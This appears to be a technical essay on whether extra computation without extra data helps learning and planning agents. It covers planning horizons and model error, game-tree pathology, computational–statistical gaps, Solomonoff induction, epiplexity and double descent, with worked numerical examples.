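Shortening the horizon is one of several ways to stop a planner from exploiting errors in its model. Arumugam and colleagues prove a more general result for any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the loss caused by the restriction itself plus twice the largest error in evaluating any policy in the set. Adding policies to the set can only reduce the first term and can only increase the second.

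Arumugam and colleagues reproduced Jiang and colleagues' results, then kept the full horizon but made the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random. This lowers the estimated value of a policy that exploits a precise sequence of events in the model, because a random action may interrupt the sequence. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data increased. They suspect that the randomness also shortens the effective horizon, because random actions make distant states harder to predict.

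In another experiment, they varied the size of the policy but not the horizon. The task was Lunar Lander, in which the agent must land a simulated spacecraft gently. They learned a model from 40,000 episodes and used it to train policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks kept doing better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual game. A planner can therefore overfit without looking further ahead.

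The horizon also matters in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers the rewards by watching an expert. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) prove a bound with the same two terms, but with the number of expert decisions in place of the number of observations. They also extend two existing algorithms to learn the horizon along with the rewards. Their experiments on four tasks support the prediction that a shorter horizon can work better when there are few demonstrations.

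Their explanation is that a longer horizon enlarges the class of policies. But their definition of the class lets the rewards vary, which makes this explanation less convincing than it is in Jiang and colleagues' setting. Even at a discount factor of 0, a suitable reward function can make any policy optimal, so the class already seems to contain every policy. Their bound still gets looser as the horizon grows, through the same factor of h².

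### Tasks that reward foresight

The best horizon also depends on how much planning ahead helps in the task. If actions don't affect which state comes next, an agent only needs to take the highest immediate reward. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses two related measures. One is the largest change in next-state probabilities that a different action can cause, and the other is the difference in value between the best and worst states.

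An earlier bound by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, which Lefebvre and Durand restate and tighten, shows how much these measures matter. Suppose the best policy requires a discount factor of 0.99, but the agent plans with 0.9. If changing the action shifts at most 10% of the probability between next states, and the values of the best and worst states differ by 1, planning with the shorter horizon reduces value by at most about 8.3. The general formula above allows a loss of up to 90.

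A finite MDP also has a discount factor, called the Blackwell discount factor, beyond which the optimal policy stops changing. Planning further than that can't improve the policy even with a perfect model, but it can still add error when the model is estimated.

Lefebvre and Durand tested how the Blackwell discount factor changes when the agent can't distinguish all the states. They generated 10,000 MDPs with ten states and merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one observation. The discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell. With a single observation it was 0, because the agent couldn't use information about where it was.

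They also trained agents on Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, with five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, agents with the longest planning horizon (a discount factor of 0.98) earned the most reward. With some sensor noise, agents with a shorter horizon could do better, and with a lot of noise, agents failed to learn at any horizon.

### A longer horizon with the same learned model

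These experiments retrained the agent or recomputed its model for each dataset. A more direct test of added computation keeps the learned model fixed and changes only how far ahead the agent looks. *HaM-World* (2026) includes such a test on four simulated control tasks. The agent learned a model from 100,000 steps of experience, with a planning horizon of six steps. At each step it used the model to score possible action sequences, took the first action of its plan, and planned again from its new observation. The returns (total rewards) at different horizons were:

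| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return, and its horizon | Return at 20 steps | Planning time at 20 steps, relative to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 at 12 steps | 61.7 | 4.6 times |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 at 14 steps | 168.1 | 3.3 times |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 at 6 steps | 36.0 | 3.2 times |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 at 6 steps | 126.0 | 3.3 times |

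On three of the four tasks, the agent did worse looking 20 steps ahead than six, even though it spent more than three times as long planning. On Finger Spin, its return fell by 86%. But with no new data or training, looking 12 or 14 steps ahead helped on the other two tasks where six wasn't best.

Accumulating model error is probably part of the explanation. On Finger Spin, the model's prediction error rose from 0.72 at three steps ahead to 11.55 at 20 steps. But the error at 20 steps was even higher on Reacher Easy, where the return fell by only 16%. The planner also used the same number of samples at every horizon, although there are many more possible action sequences at 20 steps. The test doesn't separate the effect of model error from the effect of too few samples, and it used only three training runs per task.

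### The cost of exponential branching

Cannell's argument about branching futures concerns this second difficulty, the number of futures to search. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng analysed it in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002). Their planner uses a simulator of the task to sample C possible next states for each action from the current state. It repeats this from each sampled state to a chosen depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the sampled outcomes of each action and choosing the best action at each state.

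With |A| actions and C samples of each, the tree has (|A|C)^d endpoints at depth d. With two actions and five samples of each, every further step multiplies the number of endpoints by ten. The tree's size doesn't depend on the number of states in the task, so the method can handle tasks with far too many states to list. Kearns and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any planner that has only a simulator must call it a number of times that grows exponentially with the horizon.

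These calls count as computation if the simulator is accurate and already available. In a small MDP, even the computation needn't grow exponentially with the number of steps planned, because many futures pass through the same states. With 10 states and 2 actions, planning one step further takes about 200 multiplications, so planning 100 steps ahead takes about 20,000.

Without a simulator, the agent may have to try the branches in the real task. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) considers tasks in which the agent starts from the same state each time and an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, the agent may have to try about half of the |A|^T sequences to have an even chance of finding it. With two actions, this takes about 5,000 steps when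 T is 10 and about 10 million when T is 20.

Here the need for data grows exponentially with the length of the task, not with the agent's choice of horizon. Looking only five steps ahead doesn't make it easier for an agent to find a reward that takes 20 correct actions. The growth is exponential only if the task has a great many distinct states. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an algorithm whose data needs are at most |S| × |A| × T for tasks of this type. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, that limit is 400.

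Common benchmarks are often much easier than the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues computed the full structure of 155 deterministic tasks, including 67 based on Atari games. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would give the best average result if it acted at random from then on. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved 80 of these 104 tasks within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

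"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" defines an "effective horizon" that combines how many steps an agent must search exhaustively with how many random continuations it needs to evaluate each endpoint. The paper's bound on the data needed grows exponentially with this horizon. In most of the 155 tasks, the effective horizon is much shorter than the task.

### Game trees in which deeper search is worse

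Looking ahead can also mislead an agent that knows the rules perfectly. A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it estimates the value of the positions where it stops. It then works backwards by minimax, assuming that each player picks their best move. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found game trees in which searching deeper made the result less reliable, an effect Nau called pathology.

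A simple model shows how this happens. Every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The outcomes of different positions at the search limit are independent, and about 62% of positions are won at every level. The program misjudges 10% of the positions it evaluates, however deep they are. It then misjudges the starting position with these probabilities:

| Moves searched | Chance of misjudging the starting position |
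|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. If the program mistakes either of those for a loss for the opponent, it judges the original position to be won. Such mistakes can accumulate as the program works back up the tree.

Deeper search usually helps in real chess, so the model must leave something out. Nau and others found that one important omission is that neighbouring positions tend to be similar. If a player is a queen ahead, most positions a few moves later will also be good for that player, so a single misjudged position is less likely to change the result. Judea Pearl pointed out that the model also leaves out lines of play that end early, for example in checkmate, where a deeper search finds exact results instead of estimates.

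In *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), Nau, Mitja Luštrek and colleagues found that pathology is more likely when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions differ a lot, and the evaluation uses only a few distinct values. They found cases of it in chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. Deeper search can therefore do harm in some positions of a game even if it helps in most.

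Nau also tested another way of working backwards, in which the program treats each estimate as a probability of winning, rather than as the position's true value, and combines the probabilities. Under some conditions, this method chose better moves than minimax at the same search depth.

### Bounds that barely depend on the horizon

A longer horizon seems to need more data partly because a fixed error becomes a smaller share of the total possible reward. If an agent can earn up to 1 per step, an error of 5 is half of the possible total over 10 steps but 5% of it over 100 steps. Many theorists therefore rescale the rewards so that the total in one episode, a complete run of the task, is at most 1.

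In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed grows at least polynomially with the horizon, even after this rescaling. Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They proved that for tasks with a limited number of states and actions, the number of episodes needs to grow only with the logarithm of the horizon. Their algorithm takes an impractical amount of computation, but Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Du soon found an efficient one with a similar guarantee.

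In the later bound, the main term in the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy is |S||A|/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 episodes, whether an episode lasts 10 steps or 100. But those episodes contain 80,000 steps if each lasts 10 steps, and 800,000 if each lasts 100. Whether planning further ahead needs more data therefore depends on whether one example is an episode or a step. The result for the visible steps of a long calculation also depends on what counts as one example.

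Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen had earlier counted single transitions instead of episodes. The number of transitions needed grows with the cube of the horizon if the allowed error in total reward is fixed, but only in proportion to the horizon if the error is fixed as a share of the largest possible total. In both cases, a longer task in a small world doesn't need exponentially more data.

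These guarantees are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Their agents had to make one plan from a small random sample and couldn't collect more data, whereas the algorithms with the horizon-free bounds explore the task themselves and track how uncertain their estimates are. The guarantees also assume that the same transition probabilities apply at every step, so every part of a long episode provides data about the same small model.

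### Planners that allow for their own uncertainty

A certainty-equivalent planner ignores the chance that its estimated model is wrong. Suppose a trader can sell a crate of papayas locally for $5 or send it to a distant market that pays $10. To get there, the crate must survive ten stages, each with the same unknown probability of success. The trader has seen crates go through three stages in total, and they survived all three.

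The trader's best single estimate is that crates always survive. A certainty-equivalent planner that looks ten stages ahead therefore expects $10 and ships the crate. If the true survival rate is 80% per stage, the crate arrives only 11% of the time, so shipping is worth about $1.07. A planner that looks only two stages ahead sees no payment from shipping and takes the $5. It does better because its short horizon leaves out the later stages, where its model is most misleading.

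A Bayesian planner considers every possible survival rate and weights each by how well it fits the evidence. If it starts with all rates equally likely, then after three successes it gives a probability of 4/(4 + k) to surviving k more stages. For ten stages this is 29%, so shipping is worth $2.86 and the planner takes the $5. If another market paid $10 only three stages away, the probability would be 57% and shipping would be worth $5.71. The Bayesian planner would ship the crate there, but the planner with the two-stage horizon would miss the opportunity.

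By its own probabilities, the Bayesian planner can't expect to lose by looking further ahead, because it considers every policy a short-sighted planner might choose and judges them all over the full horizon. It therefore doesn't need a short horizon to protect it from errors in its model. As with Good's theorem, this guarantee is only as reliable as the planner's probabilities.

Allowing for uncertainty generally takes much more computation than the 20,000 multiplications for an ordinary 100-step plan. The planner has to consider what it might learn on the way, because each observation changes its beliefs and may change its later actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 20 combinations of action and next state at each step, so there are about 10 trillion possible histories over ten steps. Many of them lead to the same beliefs, so a good program can merge them, but exact planning is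 still feasible only for very small tasks.

Less demanding methods estimate where the model is unreliable. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) train an agent to predict how much its model's errors will accumulate from a given state over a given number of steps. The agent then combines value estimates from different horizons, giving less weight to those with larger predicted errors. It learns these predictions from stored experience, so they need no additional data.

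Xiao and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze of four rooms, where the model is perfect in three and completely wrong in the fourth. The value estimates diverged when the agent used a fixed horizon. The adaptive agent planned further in the rooms where the model was right, and it did better than both the fixed-horizon agent and an agent without a model.

Data from related tasks can also let an agent safely plan further ahead. In *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022), the agent faces a series of tasks with similar transition probabilities. It combines the average from earlier tasks with its observations of the new one, and relies more on the average when the tasks are alike or new observations are few. In a test with 5 to 50 observations of each action in each state, giving more weight to the correct average reduced the planning loss and lengthened the best horizon without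 any additional data from the new task.

### Does free disposal solve the problem?

Soares's argument still holds for a fixed dataset and a fixed way of scoring policies, since a planner that can look 100 steps ahead can also look three steps ahead. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the agent could choose a good horizon from its data. It divided the data into three parts, made plans from two at each discount factor, and tested the plans in a model built from the third. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor at every sample size.

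This test compares 11 discount factors on three splits of the data, so the agent has to compute 33 plans instead of one. The test isn't fully reliable, because a model built from a few observations can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is. Still, the extra computation improves the agent's choice in this case because the agent uses some of it to check its plans.

The free-disposal view is harder to defend for computation budgets that are large enough for a long plan but too small to treat uncertainty properly. An agent in this range can do 20,000 multiplications but can't consider 10 trillion histories. If it uses the extra computation to look further ahead in the same estimated model, as in the Finger Spin test, it may do much worse than before. It can avoid this by keeping its old horizon or by testing several, but only if its designer has given it a reason not to use the longest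 horizon it can compute.

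## When does extra computation reduce the data needed?

Free disposal guarantees only that a larger budget doesn't increase the number of examples an agent needs for a fixed target. On some problems, a larger budget greatly reduces that number. A small sample may contain enough information to determine the answer, but finding that answer takes a slow search, and faster methods need more examples. Theorists call this difference in the number of examples needed a computational–statistical gap. Where there is one, an agent that has enough computation for the slow search learns from less data, the opposite of what the anonymous commenter predicted.

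### Finding three bits among a hundred

Suppose each example is a row of 100 random bits with a label. The label is the parity of three particular bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Noise then flips 10% of the labels at random. The learner knows all of this except which three bits matter.

There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so identifying the right choice takes about 17.3 bits of information. A label that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits of information. Therefore, no method can reliably find the right three bits from fewer than about 30 examples.

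The true triple of bits and any one wrong triple predict different labels on about half of the examples. Where they differ, the label agrees with the true triple 90% of the time. The probability that the wrong triple fits m examples at least as well as the true one is then at most 0.8^m, by a standard bound. There are 161,699 wrong triples, so the probability that any of them fits at least as well is at most 161,699 × 0.8^m, and 68 examples are enough to bring this below 5%. If noise flips 20% of the labels, the same calculation gives 143 examples, and at 30% it gives 352.

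Testing every triple on 68 examples takes about 11 million comparisons, which is nothing for a computer. But the search grows quickly with the number of relevant bits. With 10% noise, 95% confidence and a billion comparisons per second, the figures are:

| Relevant bits | Candidates | Examples that suffice | Time to test every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 68 | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 75 million | 95 | 7 seconds |
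| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 151 | 30 days |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 228 | 3.9 million years |

As in the earlier finite-class bound, the number of examples needed rises slowly while the search time grows very quickly. The learner can't shorten the search by improving a partly correct answer, because a partly correct answer matches the labels no more often than any other wrong answer. For example, a candidate with two of the three right bits matches the labels only half of the time.

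### What faster methods pay in examples

Without noise, the learner can find which bits count towards the parity by solving linear equations. Each example gives one equation with 100 unknowns, one for each bit. Solving 100 independent equations takes about a million steps, regardless of how many bits count. A set of 105 random examples gives 100 independent equations about 97% of the time.

Exhaustive search needs fewer examples than this. With 20 relevant bits and no noise, 74 examples are enough for 95% confidence. But testing every candidate would take about 34,000 years, even if the learner dropped each one at its first wrong prediction. With 31 more examples, the learner can avoid nearly all of this computation.

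Noise makes the algebra unreliable, because one wrong label usually makes the whole solution wrong. The learner can still pick 100 independent equations at random, solve them, and test the solution on the full sample, repeating until all 100 labels are correct. The true solution matches about 90% of the labels, while a wrong one matches about half. With 1,000 examples, this takes about 68,000 attempts on average. With only 228, it takes about 1.5 million, because each attempt uses almost half of the sample and is more likely to include a wrong label.

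Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method that uses far more data. It adds together pairs of examples that have the same first 20 bits, which cancels those bits. Three more rounds cancel another 60, and the learner can then work out which of the remaining 20 bits matter. Each final example combines 16 noisy labels, so its label is right only 51.4% of the time, and the learner needs tens of thousands of these examples. It has to start with about 4.3 million examples to find enough matches in every round.

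For 20 relevant bits and 10% noise, at a billion steps per second, the methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test every candidate | 228 | 3.9 million years |
| Guess 100 correct labels and solve | 228 | 25 minutes |
| Guess 100 correct labels and solve | 1,000 | 1 minute |
| Cancel bits by combining examples | 4.3 million | a few seconds |

More data reduces the time, but by much less than exhaustive search suggests, because guessing labels takes only 25 minutes with the same 228 examples. The slowness of exhaustive search therefore isn't evidence that every method is slow. All of these methods become far too slow on longer inputs. With 1,000 bits per example, guessing correct labels would take more than 10^45 attempts. No known method for noisy parity has a running time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input when any number of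 bits may matter, but nobody has proved that no such method exists.

### Gaps that depend on hardness conjectures

In most of the theory, researchers can prove without unproven assumptions that a slow learner succeeds with few examples and that a fast one succeeds with many. To show that no fast learner could succeed with few, they have to assume that some other problem is computationally hard.

In *Computational Sample Complexity*, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) asked whether some tasks are infeasible to learn from a small sample but feasible to learn from a larger one. They defined computational sample complexity as the number of examples a polynomial-time learner needs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they proved that this number can exceed ordinary sample complexity by an arbitrarily large amount, whether or not the examples are noisy.

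Even simple rules can take more examples to learn when computation is limited. *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* describes a class of decision lists, which are chains of instructions such as "if bit 7 is on, answer yes; otherwise, if bit 3 is on, answer no". A learner with unlimited computation needs only a fixed number of examples, however many bits there are. Under a cryptographic assumption, a polynomial-time learner needs a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to the number of bits.

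In *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (2012), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Eran Tromer extended the idea to tasks where no hypothesis in the class is perfect. They showed that, for an artificial task, running time can fall exponentially when the number of examples grows only polynomially, but they could only conjecture that natural problems behave the same way.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) proves a tradeoff between computation and data without cryptographic assumptions. Its construction also shows how computation can replace data. It uses logical formulas with n yes-or-no variables. A solution is a choice of values that makes the formula true, and finding one is a standard hard problem.

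Each rule in their class belongs to one formula. An input consists of a formula and a position. If the formula is the rule's own, the rule outputs the digit at that position in a coded version of the formula's solution. For any other formula, it outputs 0. A learner that sees one input with the rule's own formula can therefore learn in two ways:

1. With plenty of time, it tries up to 2^n assignments, finds the solution, and knows the whole rule.
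2. With little time, it collects the digits of the coded solution from further examples. It needs a number of examples proportional to n.

The class has a VC dimension of one, so a few examples are enough for the slow learner at any n. A fast learner that also needed only a few could be used to solve formulas quickly. Someone with a hard formula could run the learner on it and guess the labels it needs. Ten labels can be guessed in only 1,024 ways. Because the code is redundant, they could recover the whole solution from the learner's predictions if most of the predicted digits were correct.

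Blanc and colleagues' result assumes that RP ≠ NP, which roughly means that no fast randomized algorithm solves every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If so, no polynomial-time learner succeeds on this class when the number of examples grows only like log n. Under the stronger assumption that solving formulas takes exponential time, the learner still needs exponential time even when the number of examples is some fixed fraction of n.

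Removing the assumption would be very hard. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant observed in 1988 that if RP = NP, polynomial-time learners can learn almost every commonly studied class from a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. A proof that polynomial-time learners need a number of examples that grows faster than the VC dimension for one of these classes would therefore also prove that RP ≠ NP, which is a major open question in computer science.

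### A weaker learner with a larger class

*More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) shows a gap in a more natural problem. Suppose an advertiser wants to predict whether someone who types a search query will click on an advertisement. Each query contains at most three of n possible words. A halfspace gives every word a weight and predicts a click if the weights of the query's words add up to more than some threshold. The best halfspace may still make mistakes, and the learner has to come within ε of its error rate.

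Daniely and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. With 1,000 words and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they need these numbers of examples:

| Learner | Order of examples needed | With these values |
|---|---|---|
| Best halfspace, with unlimited time | n/ε² | 100,000 |
| Daniely and colleagues' fast algorithm | n²/ε² | 100 million |
| Majority label for each query | n³/ε² | 100 billion |

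The majority method keeps a table of the label the learner has seen most often for each possible query. This takes very little computation per example, but the table can label every query independently, so its VC dimension is of order n³, compared with n + 1 for the halfspaces.

In this problem, the learner with the smaller computation budget uses the larger hypothesis class, because a table is easy to fill in and the best halfspace is hard to find. Extra computation lets the agent use the smaller class, which needs a millionth as many examples in this calculation. The commenter assumed the opposite, that a larger budget leads an agent to a larger class.

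The claim that a fast learner can't match the slow one depends on a conjecture Uriel Feige made in 2002 about long lists of random conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". If a list has n variables and at least 6n conditions, almost certainly no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. Feige conjectured that no fast algorithm can prove this for typical lists whose length is a fixed multiple of n. Daniely and colleagues turn each condition of a closely related kind into two examples, and each assignment into a halfspace. The halfspace gets both examples right exactly when the assignment satisfies the condition. A fast learner that needed only about n/ε² examples could then separate satisfiable lists from random ones, which would refute the conjecture.

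The best known fast algorithm for proving that such lists are unsatisfiable needs about n^1.5 conditions. If no fast algorithm works with fewer, then n^1.499/ε² examples aren't enough to learn halfspaces quickly. Even under that assumption, nobody knows whether fast learning is possible with between n^1.5 and n² examples.

The gap also depends on the task. If some halfspace makes no errors, a fast learner can find a good one without the extra examples. If each query has at most two words, Daniely and colleagues' algorithm needs only about n·log³n/ε² examples, so the gap almost disappears.

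Daniely and colleagues describe a similar result for data without labels, by Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet. It concerns sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a combination of a few variables that accounts for as much of the variation in the data as possible. The gap Berthet and Rigollet found depends on the hardness of the planted clique problem, in which someone has to find a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network. Their learner has to report a sparse combination. Unlike the learner with the table, it can't switch to an easier representation, so the lower bound is easier to prove. Daniely and colleagues doubt that the approach carries over to labelled data.

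### Every program as a hypothesis

An agent with unlimited computation could go further and, like AIXI, consider every program that might have generated its observations. Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does this and has finite total error. The commenter's argument suggests instead that such an agent would never have enough data, because its hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension.

Solomonoff's predictor gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ) and predicts each new digit by a weighted vote of the programs that fit the sequence so far. If a program of ℓ bits generates the true sequence, the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), because that program alone contributes this much. This probability is also the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each correct digit. Each time it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or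 less, the product falls by at least half, and this can happen at most ℓ times. If the true program has 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such errors, even if the sequence never ends.

Solomonoff also proved a bound for sequences with real randomness. If the shortest program that computes the true probabilities is ℓ bits long, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most about 0.35ℓ on average.

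Solomonoff's bound is consistent with the lower bounds from VC theory, which show that no single number of examples is enough for every target. His bound depends on the target and can be very large for a complicated one. It doesn't get worse when the class grows to include longer programs, because they receive so little weight. But no computer can run the predictor, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all.

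Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, worked out what this limitation costs in examples. His learner puts all programs in a fixed order and looks for one that predicts the labels. The program in position i passes if it gets the first m(i) examples right, where

m(i) = (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6)) / ε

rounded up. For at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, the thousandth program has to pass 174 examples and the millionth has to pass 312. The required number rises with i so that the chance of accepting any bad program stays below 5%, even though there are infinitely many of them.

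Suppose the learner has an oracle that determines whether a program will ever finish on a given input. The learner skips the programs that won't finish and tests the others in order. If the true rule is in position 1,000, the learner stops there or earlier, so it needs at most 174 examples.

A learner without the oracle can't distinguish a slow program from one that will run forever, so it has to test many programs in parallel. If the thousandth program is correct but slow, the learner will start testing later programs before that one finishes, and later programs have to pass more examples. The number of examples the learner uses therefore depends on how slow the correct program is on the inputs the learner happens to receive.

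Soloveichik proves that for every computable learner for this class, there is a target rule for which the number of examples the learner requests has no limit that holds across all input distributions. With the accuracy and confidence above, for any number of examples, some input distribution will make the learner request more with a probability of 70%. The proof doesn't rely on a hardness conjecture. The target rule simulates the learner, computes which labels would make it request the most examples, and gives it those labels.

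The learner with the oracle needs far less data, and its only advantage is computation. But no finite increase in a computation budget provides such an oracle, and few real tasks contain a simulation of the agent trying to learn them. The theorem also partly supports the commenter, because a computable learner that widens its class from one of finite VC dimension to all programs loses its fixed bound on the number of examples. Soloveichik describes this loss as a consequence of combining universality with computability.

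### Randomness that turns into structure

For some tasks, no amount of data makes up for too little computation. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer output that no fast program can distinguish from truly random digits. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A pseudorandom generator might expand a 128-bit seed into a million bits of output. An agent with unlimited computation could try all 2^128 seeds. After about 140 bits of output, probably only one seed would still fit, and the agent could predict the rest. An agent limited to fast algorithms would do hardly better than chance on the next bit, even after seeing almost the whole output.

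*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) proves a related theorem about models that assign probabilities to whole strings. If such a model is fast to compute and fits the generator's output at least as well as uniform guessing does, it must be almost identical to uniform guessing. Uniform guessing does best on average on truly random strings, so a fast model that differed noticeably from it would score worse on them. But by assumption the model doesn't score worse than uniform guessing on the generator's output. Its score would therefore be a fast test for telling the generator's output from truly random strings, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

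The best model a fast agent can use here is therefore the uniform one, which it can adopt without any data. The fast agent then has nothing left to learn, while an agent with unlimited computation still has to find the seed. The commenter is thus right that added computation creates more to learn when each agent is measured against its own best model. But added computation also makes it possible to succeed on a fixed benchmark that the fast agent can't meet, such as predicting the next bit correctly.

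Fortnow also points out that a good fast model may exist but be infeasible to find. Suppose the data consist of encrypted messages, each followed by the original text. A program that contains the key can predict the text quickly, but a fast learner that could find this program from the data would have broken the cipher. So an agent can have enough computation to use a model but not enough to learn it.

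*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can find in data. For each program that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit T, add the program's length in bits to the average number of bits needed to encode the data with those probabilities. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program with the smallest total. The average number of bits that program needs to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that still looks random to the observer.

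By the free-disposal argument, the total can't rise when T increases, but the division between structure and randomness can change. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator is almost entirely random to a polynomial-time observer. An observer with time to try every seed could use the generator as its model, and would then describe the million-bit output with a short program and only 128 bits of randomness.

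They also estimated epiplexity by training neural networks on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The network saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. For rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns, it quickly learned to predict perfectly, and the epiplexity was low. For rule 30 it made no progress, so the output looked random to it. For rule 54 it kept improving as it trained, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a bounded observer can learn from its output.

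Finzi and colleagues tested added computation more directly by training networks on chess games, with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first makes the task harder because the network has to work out how the position might have arisen. This order led to higher epiplexity with larger computation budgets but made no difference with small ones, probably because the networks with small budgets learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

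Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity usually to grow with the computation budget. They derive this from assumptions about how neural networks improve with size and data, so it need not hold for all data, and they found an exception in rule 54. With a moderate budget, a network learned approximate laws about patterns that move and collide, and epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, a network that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly. Epiplexity then dropped sharply, because the rule is much shorter than a catalogue of patterns. Finzi and colleagues consider this uncommon in natural data, where a network can rarely learn a short exact rule.

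Even where a larger budget reveals more structure, the agent may not have enough data to make use of it. Suppose the best program within a small budget has 1,000 bits and encodes each example in 0.9 bits. A larger budget also allows a program of 20,000 bits that encodes each example in 0.5 bits. The totals are:

| Examples | Total with the short program | Total with the long program |
|---|---|---|
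| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 25,000 bits |
| 47,500 | 43,750 bits | 43,750 bits |
| 100,000 | 91,000 bits | 70,000 bits |

With 10,000 examples, the epiplexity is 1,000 bits on either budget because the short program is still the best choice. With 100,000 examples, the larger budget raises it to 20,000 bits. As with extra parents in a Bayesian network, the longer program is worth its length only when there are enough data. The definition selects the best program using the true distribution of the data, but a real agent has to find that program from a sample. As with the cipher, finding the program can take far more computation than running it.

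## What happens when neural networks get more computation but no more data?

Neural networks allow a direct test of the 2015 disagreement because researchers can increase computation while holding the training data fixed. The extra computation can go into training, through a larger network or more passes over the same data, or into answering questions after training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines the second use, test-time scaling, as spending more computation on an answer while the network's parameters stay frozen.

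Both uses can make results worse, but in most of the experiments the damage shrank or disappeared when researchers changed the procedure and kept the extra computation.

### Error that falls, rises and falls again

Researchers traditionally expected a model's error on new cases to follow a U-shaped curve, falling as the model gains parameters and then rising as it starts to overfit. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that the error can then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. They trained a simple kind of network, adjusting only its last layer, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the network could only just fit every training image and could not predict new images at all. Beyond that point, which they call the interpolation threshold, the error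 fell below the bottom of the U.

Linear regression gives an idea of where the peak comes from. Suppose a learner has 100 examples with noisy labels. If several settings of the weights fit equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. For independent, normally distributed features, a standard calculation gives the average squared error that the noise adds to new predictions, as a multiple of the noise's own variance:

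| Weights | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 weights, the learner has hardly any choice of fit and must use extreme weights to match the noisy labels. With 1,000 weights, many fits are perfect, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across them. The table leaves out another source of error, which is that the examples can't determine all the weights when there are more than 100.

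Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in larger networks that classify images or translate sentences, and also when they kept the network the same and only trained it for longer. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. This complexity grows with training time as well as network size, and test error tends to peak where the complexity equals the number of training examples. A large network can pass through the peak if training continues long enough. A medium-sized network that only just fits the data by the end of training does better if training stops early.

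Near the peak, even extra data can hurt performance. Some translation networks performed worse when trained on 18,000 examples than on 4,000, because the larger sample moved the peak to networks of their size.

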